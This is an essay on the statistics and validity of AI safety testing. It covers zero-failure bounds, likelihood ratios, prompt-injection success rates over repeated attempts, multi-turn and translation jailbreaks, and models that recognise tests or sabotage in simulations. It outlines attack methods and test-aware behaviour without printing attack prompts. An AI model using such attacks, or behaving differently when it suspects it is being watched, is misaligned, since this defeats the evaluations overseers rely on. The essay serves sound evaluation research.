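Suppose a company promises to release a chatbot only if fewer than one hostile request in 1,000 would get a prohibited answer. It tries 520 hostile requests, and the chatbot refuses them all. But a chatbot that fails exactly one time in 1,000 would also pass this test about 59% of the time, so the company has not tested enough to know whether its chatbot meets the limit.

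### What zero failures can rule out

If a system fails at rate *p* and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean result is less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 clean prompts the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174, and the company would need about 3,000 clean prompts to lower it to one in 1,000.

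The usual formula for a margin of error is useless when a test finds no failures, because it gives an estimated failure rate of zero with a margin of zero. Doctors have the same problem with complications that nobody has seen yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites emergency-medicine researchers who recommend the rule of three or an exact calculation.

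If hostile users make 100,000 attempts a month, a bound of 0.57% allows for up to 570 successes, though the true number could be zero. To bring the bound down to one success a month, the company would need about 300,000 clean trials.

The bound also applies only to the kind of trial that produced it. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model declined all 300 single requests for prohibited help with elections, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. In 120 longer conversations on the same subject, where a simulated user escalated step by step, the model behaved inappropriately about 9% of the time.

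In a bounty, it makes more sense to count each tester as one trial than each message. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the share of testers who would succeed is 1.6%. If 1,000 people of the same skill had tried equally hard, up to 16 might have succeeded.

If a developer reports a failure rate of "0%" without the number of trials, readers can't tell how much evidence the result gives. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that the figure may not mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it down.

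### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one of two specific possibilities about how risky a system is. It is the chance of the result if the system is the riskier of the two, divided by the chance if it is the safer. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio well below 1 strongly favours the safer possibility. Multiplying the odds that the system is the riskier one before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it.

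Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to clean results on safety benchmarks. Her main example is AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% would complete the test without a harmful response 59% of the time, and one with half that rate would do so 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before a clean result should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards.

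Passing all 520 prompts is strong evidence against higher failure rates. A system that fails 1% of the time would almost never do so, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would do so about 7% of the time. In the 0.5% case, a pass would lower the chance that the system is the riskier one from 50% to 7%.

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
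|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The ratio also depends on how far apart the two failure rates are. A run of 520 clean prompts favours a rate of 0.05% over 1% by a factor of more than 140, but barely separates 0.05% from 0.1%. It is good evidence that a system doesn't fail often, but it can't show whether one system with a low failure rate fails half as often as another.

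How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, Kaur calculates that a company needs a ratio of 0.01 before it releases. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. A company could do this calculation and publish it before testing, which would provide much of what the safety frameworks leave out.

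For very rare harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She assumes nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Below a harm rate of about one in 72,000, even that many clean results would not halve the odds that the system is the riskier one. The 100,000 limit is a judgement about budgets, and automated testing may raise it. Getting that many independent prompts is probably harder than paying for them.

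In a test of 520 prompts, a system with a harm rate of 1% would fail about five times on average, and one with half that rate between two and three times. Kaur writes that at a rate of 1%, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure, but both results favour the safer system, the single failure less strongly. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the less safe system by a ratio of 1.54, and it moves the odds more than a test with no failures does.

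### Tests that safe systems also fail

The same reasoning applies to skilled testers who adapt. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. "Safe" here means that a system's risk is acceptable, not that it can't be broken. If the campaign doesn't break the system, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. That result gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

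Suppose the campaign also breaks safe systems 90% of the time. Its success rate against unsafe systems is unchanged, but breaking a system is no longer evidence that the system is unsafe, because the campaign breaks both kinds equally often. Kaur concludes that the value of a test lies in the gap between the two rates, but an attack success rate gives only one of them.

A pass and a failure on the same test can also differ greatly in how much evidence they give. If a hard test breaks 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, a pass has a ratio of 0.1 and is strong evidence of safety, but a failure has a ratio of only 1.1 and is almost no evidence of danger. With an easy test, a failure is strong evidence of danger and a pass is only weak evidence of safety. GAO's test may have been hard, since all four chatbots failed it within half the time allowed. A fifth chatbot that lasted all 24 working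 hours would have stood out, but one more failure would have been little evidence of how that chatbot compared with the rest.

To learn the two rates, testers have to try their methods on systems they already know to be safe or unsafe. Kaur asks for a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. She says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate for safe systems is harder to measure because nobody has a chatbot that everyone agrees is safe. A cautious upper estimate would be enough, though.

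A contest that gives models code names would be a good place for Gray Swan to enter a deliberately weakened model without telling the testers. If the testers didn't find its weakness in the time allowed, their failure to break another model would be poor evidence that the other model was safe.

### Where the assumptions fail

Kaur's calculations for benchmarks assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are rarely independent. People write them in families of variations on a template, and a system that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures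 then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

CCDH's test of ChatGPT is an extreme case because each family consisted of one prompt sent 20 times. Its published counts imply a correlation of at least 0.75 between responses to the same prompt, so its 1,200 responses give less evidence than 80 independent ones would. If the 60 prompts are a sample of what teenagers might ask, the margin of error around the 53% harm rate is about 11 points, compared with 3 points if all the responses are treated as independent.

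Sending each prompt only once can give a misleading result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a single answer disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Repeating each prompt gives a more reliable result, but the developer then has to say whether it is counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, which Anthropic tested on 328 prompts with five responses each. Anthropic reported harmful responses to four prompts, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

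Trials are least independent when the tester adapts to the model's answers. An expert who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial, not 100. An independent repeat needs a different tester who starts from scratch. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse her method, because it makes a small test look large.

Her harm rates are also assumptions, since published estimates for leading models are sparse and depend on the grading rule. She did not measure the campaign figures of 0.9 and 0.1, which are only illustrations. All the calculations so far also depend on the test resembling real use, which adding more prompts cannot guarantee.

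### Nova Premier's lead over Claude

In the test that Amazon commissioned, ActiveFence flagged 12.0% of Nova Premier's responses and 20.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on the number of prompts, which Amazon did not publish. If the samples are independent, with *n* prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.206 × 0.794) / *n*].

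With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 percentage points, so the gap of 8.6 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. With 500 prompts, the gap is 3.7 standard errors, and two equally safe models would differ by that much or more about one time in 5,000. The gap becomes statistically significant by the usual standard at around 140 prompts.

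If ActiveFence collected one response per prompt, it can't have used exactly 100 prompts, because 20.6% of 100 is not a whole number. It could have used 500, since all three published rates would then correspond to whole numbers of flagged responses: 60 for Premier, 103 for Claude and 112 for GPT-4.1. Many other numbers would also fit after rounding, so the rates are only weak evidence of how many prompts it used.

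All three models apparently received the same prompts, so a paired analysis would be better. It compares two models only on the prompts where their results differed. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, Premier was flagged on 12 and Claude on 21, and that both were flagged on 8 of the same prompts. That leaves 13 prompts where only Claude was flagged and 4 where only Premier was. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. Pairing can therefore turn a doubtful result into a fairly convincing one without further testing, but it requires the results for each prompt.

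### Four successes in four covert tests

GAO's investigators got viable information from all four chatbots they tested. One real success is enough to show that something is possible. Kaur measures the strength of such evidence as one divided by the chance of a false positive. If GAO's experts would wrongly call a useless plan viable one time in 20, their approval of a plan favours "this chatbot can do it" over "it can't" by 20 to 1. The expert review and site visits therefore supported GAO's conclusion more than a longer list of failed tests without such checks would have.

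The tests give much less evidence about how often an attacker would succeed. If all four tests had the same success rate, four successes would put the 95% lower bound on that rate at 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. But GAO tested four different products in two scenarios, so there is no reason to expect a single rate. With one success in one test, the lower bound for any one chatbot is 5%, so investigators like these might succeed against ChatGPT one time in ten or every time.

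Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points could take nearly 100 investigators per chatbot, each working without the others' notes. At up to 12 hours per investigator, testing one chatbot could take about 1,200 hours.

### A hundred attempts on the same scenario

Prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded more often when attackers had more attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives the same figures for one and 100 attempts, along with 100-attempt rates of 87.8% for GPT-5.1 and 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.5 system card that Gray Swan took the attacks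 from its public contest and kept those that had worked on several models.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Both predictions are too high, the first slightly and the second by a lot.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The easy ones break early, and later attempts go to scenarios that hardly ever break. Suppose that 37% of scenarios never broke and that each attempt on the others had a 7.5% chance of success. The success rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what The Decoder reports. Other mixtures would fit three numbers equally well, and some of the scenarios that seem unbreakable might break on the thousandth attempt. By the rule of three, 100 failed attempts on a scenario are still consistent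 with a success rate of up to 3% per attempt.

When some scenarios are easier to break than others, the formula for independent attempts overestimates how many a persistent attacker will break. Learning from each refusal has the opposite effect, because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A customer therefore can't work out the risk from persistent attackers using a single-attempt rate alone, and should ask for the rate at several numbers of attempts.

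The newer Claude Opus 5 shows the same unevenness at much lower rates. Anthropic had Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 in 8,000. If all the scenarios had been equally easy to break, those successes would have fallen in about 27 of them, but they fell in 13. In a test where the model operated a computer, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, compared with about nine if all had been equally easy to break.

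The 0.54% average greatly understates the risk for a company that uses the model on a task like that one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on all its prompt injection tests.

The difference between attempts and scenarios also affects how to interpret a success rate of zero. Opus 4.5 with reasoning on withstood every attack in an earlier version of the computer test, and Anthropic wrote that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark". The other success rates that Anthropic gives for 200 attempts in that test are all multiples of one fourteenth, so that version probably had 14 scenarios too. If the 2,800 attempts (200 per scenario) were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.1% of attempts. But with a sample of 14 scenarios,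 up to 19% of similar scenarios could be breakable. In the 2026 test, attacks succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.8, in 7 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic had planned to develop stronger attacks in the meantime, so the earlier zero may have been due as much to weaker attacks as to the model's resistance.

### When attack success rates can be compared

On Anthropic's newer benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding with one attempt was 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. The 4.7% figure for Opus 4.5 is not comparable with these because it came from an earlier benchmark with different scenarios and attacks.

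Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Increasing the sample size doesn't help meet either condition.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods fails the first condition. The researchers gave one method 392 responses to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the other method got a single response. The first scored 89% and the second 31% against the same model. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per try would get at least one in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another. In their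 own experiment, an older open model gave harmful answers to 83% of plain requests, with no jailbreak, when each was repeated 50 times.

A test can give misleading results if its prompts don't clearly ask for prohibited content. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about politics from a well-known study and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

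It can also go wrong at the judge, even an accurate one. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

In one example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge assesses 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one scores 46% and the other 60%.

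By the same formula, grading error alone could explain the gap in Amazon's comparison. Suppose that Premier and Claude both gave prohibited answers 10% of the time, and that the graders caught nine in ten of these. If the graders also wrongly flagged 3% of Premier's harmless answers and 13% of Claude's, the flag rates would be about 12% and 21%. Using 10,000 prompts would only make this gap look more certain. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ActiveFence could rule it out by publishing the graders' error rates for each model.

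Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that some benchmarks try to solve this by requiring everyone to use the same judge. This removes one difference between studies, but the judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

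News coverage can create a false comparison that the developer did not make. VentureBeat presents attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Opus 4.5 as results of adaptive attacks on coding agents, but they come from the benchmark of collected attacks. Anthropic's table for the adaptive test on coding agents gives 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200, both with reasoning on. The article rightly warns that developers' results differ in the number of attempts and in what counts as success.

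Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only sets out to show that a failure can happen, so their argument does not affect GAO's main finding. It matters more for rankings such as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with its rivals. In that comparison, attackers used the same attacks on each model and, with 15 attempts, succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others as their developers offer them, possibly with safeguards, which if anything favours the rivals. But Anthropic also helped to build the benchmark, and its familiarity with it could favour Claude. The gap probably reflects a real difference in resistance to these attacks, but that difference may not be tenfold.

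## Why a test may not match real use

Even a test with thousands of prompts can understate the risk, because real attackers do things the testers didn't try. It can also overstate the risk when the product has protections that the tested model lacked.

### One message or a whole conversation

Many public safety benchmarks send a model one message and grade one answer. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), researchers at the networking company Cisco, compared this with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 466 attacks in longer conversations. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single messages and 8% to 88% of the time in conversations.

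| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally safe on single messages, but in conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, reports that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as in single messages.

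The three Nova models did much better in conversations, which is odd if follow-up messages only give an attacker more chances. The choice of prompts may explain part of this, because Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates and the two tests seem to cover different topics and techniques. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of extra messages and different requests.

A model can also become more likely to recognize manipulation as a conversation goes on. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, used the same automated attacker against GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the first message, the two models gave unsafe answers at similar rates (35% and 32%). By the fourth, the rate had risen to 79% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4% for Claude, which pointed out the manipulation in 39% of its answers. A single-message test would have missed this difference.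 Claude's low rate may depend on a weak attacker, though. When the attacker was a copy of Claude, the rate was 49% at the second message. Later figures in that test are unreliable because the attacker increasingly refused to continue.

An average over many kinds of attack can also hide which kinds are dangerous. *APort Vault* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that authorise payments. In one category of attack, follow-up messages raised successes from 1 to 112 in about 2,180 attempts, while the other categories barely changed.

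A fixed list of single messages usually makes a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker, as GAO saw when its published prompts failed and its improvised ones worked. The obvious remedy is to test with conversations as well, and Cisco proposes three rules for using the results:

1. Publish the success rate for each of five conversational strategies, such as role-play, with every release.
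2. Hold a release for review if the success rate rises by more than three percentage points for any of the three most successful single-message techniques or the three worst topics.
3. Review by hand any model whose rates for single messages and conversations differ by more than 15 points. This would have caught eight of the 15 models.

The first rule would expose the kind of concentrated weakness that *APort Vault* found. Its three-point limit is probably too tight. Cisco chose it to exceed the largest margin of error for any model's single-message rate, 2.1 points, but that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, and a single technique has far fewer. The third rule measures the gap between a model's rates on the two tests, but the rates themselves matter more. A model that failed 60% of the time on both tests would pass, while Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest conversation rate, would need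 a review. None of the rules sets a maximum success rate for release.

Cisco sells a security product called AI Defense and states that the findings are meant to inform products like it. The company concludes that no model is safe enough by itself and that customers need protection around it, which is also the argument for buying AI Defense. The conclusion may well be right, and Anthropic told GAO something similar about layers of protection. But Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, so its rates may overstate the risk for products with good filters.

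In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* repeats this and puts a success rate of 88% in its headline. The article gives the same range across 15 models, 8% to 88%, as the May report, which covered everything from profanity to murder, so the 88% is almost certainly not a success rate for questions about biological weapons. Cisco does not appear to have published a report on the biology test, so the number of attempts, the grading rule and the usefulness of the answers are unknown. The same article reports that Claude refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. Stricter filters would make such false refusals more common.

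### People and harms missing from the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system. Gaikwad disagrees with researchers who conclude that human testers are becoming dispensable because automated attackers now beat them on standard benchmarks. Gaikwad's objection is that a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance, and that English-speaking teams in a few countries write most benchmarks. Searching such a list more thoroughly does not reveal the harms it omits.

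Gaikwad takes one parallel from cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or careless procedures rather than weaknesses in the mathematics.

The other parallel is medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

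Both parallels support the main point, that a sound test can leave out the people or failures that matter most. They give less support to Gaikwad's remedy of bringing in evaluators from outside the developers' community. Gaikwad credits outsiders with widening cryptography's list of threats, for example by showing that a secret key can be worked out from the time a computation takes. But the papers cited for these attacks appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, the field's own conferences. Anderson's evidence came from real fraud, so another lesson would be to study incidents more closely. Finding a gap is also not enough if the manufacturer has no reason to act. Researchers had documented the oximeters' error by 2005, and nobody fixed it.

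Studying incidents also has a weakness, because it misses the ones nobody records. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm in rural Nigeria is less likely to reach a developer than the same harm in Ohio.

Gaikwad also ran an experiment with 75 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A program translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and Gaikwad sent all the versions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. None of the English requests got an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did (9.3%). A small automated classifier graded the answers, and no native speaker checked them. If the classifier wrongly flagged about one in eleven harmless answers in the other languages, that alone would explain the gap. Llama's developer may also have trained the model to refuse the English requests,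 which are public.

If the gap is real, it resembles the one in the oximeters, where the manufacturers measured the right thing on too few kinds of people. Every request came from the English list, so the result doesn't show that whole kinds of harm are missing, as they were in cryptography. After a person chose the languages, an automated pipeline found the gap in about two hours on a laptop. Programs can evidently do much of the searching, though people may still have to decide where to search.

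The gap also seems to have shrunk. Gaikwad cites researchers who in 2023 got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating requests, although they used a different model and method.

When a test leaves out some groups of people, its results are too reassuring about how safe the model is for them. For instance, CCDH tested with two invented boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin, so its results are little evidence about a teenager who writes in Swahili. Gaikwad wants each benchmark to state which languages, countries and uses it covers, and wants regular funding for evaluators outside the West. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 African experts, is one attempt to fill these gaps. Its makers found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

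### What the testers are told to do

Two exercises can cover the same harms and still give their testers very different instructions. Some instructions are little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others run to several hundred words of rules and strategies. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm.

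They then measured how much the wording matters. They took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm: physical, psychological and loss of autonomy. For each kind, the model wrote one version that named only the general harm, one that named a narrower type, and one that added a specific example. This produced 45 sets of instructions. Another run of the same model used each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers aimed at five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total. A different model graded the answers, and 20,812 were usable.

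| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| General harm / narrower type / specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples of attacks or topics | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming the most serious danger in a test's instructions can make a model look safer. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but about 5% of the time when they mentioned deaths or a particular poison. The model probably has its strongest safeguards against notorious requests like these. A company that tells testers to concentrate on such requests may therefore see a low attack success rate and learn little about less well-known dangers.

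The difference between instructions with and without examples is the largest in the table, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. For each original set of instructions, either all nine versions had examples or none did, so the comparison is between five originals that also differed in other ways. The comparison between instructions with and without definitions of harm has the same problem.

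Feffer and colleagues conclude that the kind of harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of model. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. But the comparison depends on the targets, and these five were about equally easy to break. Cisco's conversation rates ranged from 8% to 88%, and no rewording in Feffer and colleagues' study had nearly as large an effect.

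All the attackers were also language models. A definition of harm may make a model more cautious about writing attacks, but it might help a human tester. The researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker and got the same pattern, but they did not try human attackers.

Instructions to testers can make a result too reassuring or too alarming, and readers can't tell which unless they know what the testers were told. Publishing the exact wording may help attackers, so Feffer and colleagues suggest at least describing the instructions using the 13 features. Organisers could also give different instructions to randomly chosen groups of testers. If the groups' results differed widely, readers would know not to rely on any one of them.

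### Models that recognise a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models were more likely to classify a conversation as real use if Claude had written the answers.

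A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. UK AISI asked two versions of Claude after each test whether they had just been tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who only searched the models' written reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

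A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, adjusting how strongly a model internally registered a test changed its behaviour on safety questions, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that claims based on safety benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested.

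People usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, which would make the result too reassuring. A model may also misbehave because it can tell that nothing in a simulation is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which the rate of sabotage fell almost to zero after researchers made the setting more realistic and removed some of the nudges to misbehave. The earlier results were apparently too alarming, though removing the nudges may account for much of the drop.

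Whether a test result applies to real use also depends on what made the model suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. A request for help making a bomb may look like a test whoever sends it. If a real attacker's request arouses the same suspicion, the model will treat the attacker as it treated the tester, and the result still applies. A setting such as an invented company whose only email reveals a scandal is a bigger problem, because the model will rarely see anything like it in real use.

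Using an ordinary account, as GAO and CCDH both did, removes most of the clues in the setting that a conversation is a test, because the product's instructions, filters and tools are all real. The messages can still look artificial. CCDH's script moved from hints of violence to practical questions in four messages, while a real teenager might take several weeks. Neither organisation appears to have checked whether the chatbots identified the messages as a possible test.

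OpenAI has tried to remove the clues in the messages too by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations that contained no identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Models suspected a test far less often in these simulated conversations than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in real conversations.

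The researchers used the simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They also checked the method on earlier models. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

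For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was that a certain kind of cheating with a calculator tool would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it occurred in 35.2.

The method is also poorly suited to the threats in GAO's tests. A random sample of ChatGPT conversations contains very few people planning attacks, and Williams and colleagues still recommend traditional stress tests for rare, severe harms. The method seems much more promising for ordinary users, including vulnerable ones. Outsiders can use it too, because its forecasts were weaker but still informative when the researchers started from a public collection of conversations.

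### Results that go out of date

A product can change while its model keeps the same name. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's hidden instructions during that time, which may explain part of the variation, but those updates affect users too.

Changing a single setting can affect test results as much as changing the model. When Cisco switched on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88% to 43%. A business that sees only one of these figures could badly misjudge its product if the product uses the other setting.

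Companies often answer a bad result by pointing out that the product has changed, as Google and others did after GAO's tests. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that developers gave the same reply to published tests on biological weapons. They said many of the tests had used earlier models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests.

Such a reply needs evidence, because in Cisco's results only one of the four updates compared here clearly made the model harder to break. Attacks in conversations succeeded 7.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, compared with 28.9% against the older Nova Lite. GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about as well as Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, at 16.2% compared with 11.2%.

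An old test result overstates the risk if the company has since fixed the weakness, and understates it if attackers have found better methods or the company has relaxed a filter to reduce false refusals. None of the four companies in GAO's tests has published a retest, so customers cannot tell how large the companies' improvements are.

Cisco keeps its test results current by updating a public leaderboard as new models appear. This is less useful for tracking changes to filters and account rules, because Cisco tests models outside the finished product. Williams and colleagues rerun the same measurements on real conversations after release, which also shows whether the original test predicted how the model behaves in use. Outside testers can't see those conversations, but they can publish the model version, settings and dates of their tests, and repeat a small part of the tests every few months.
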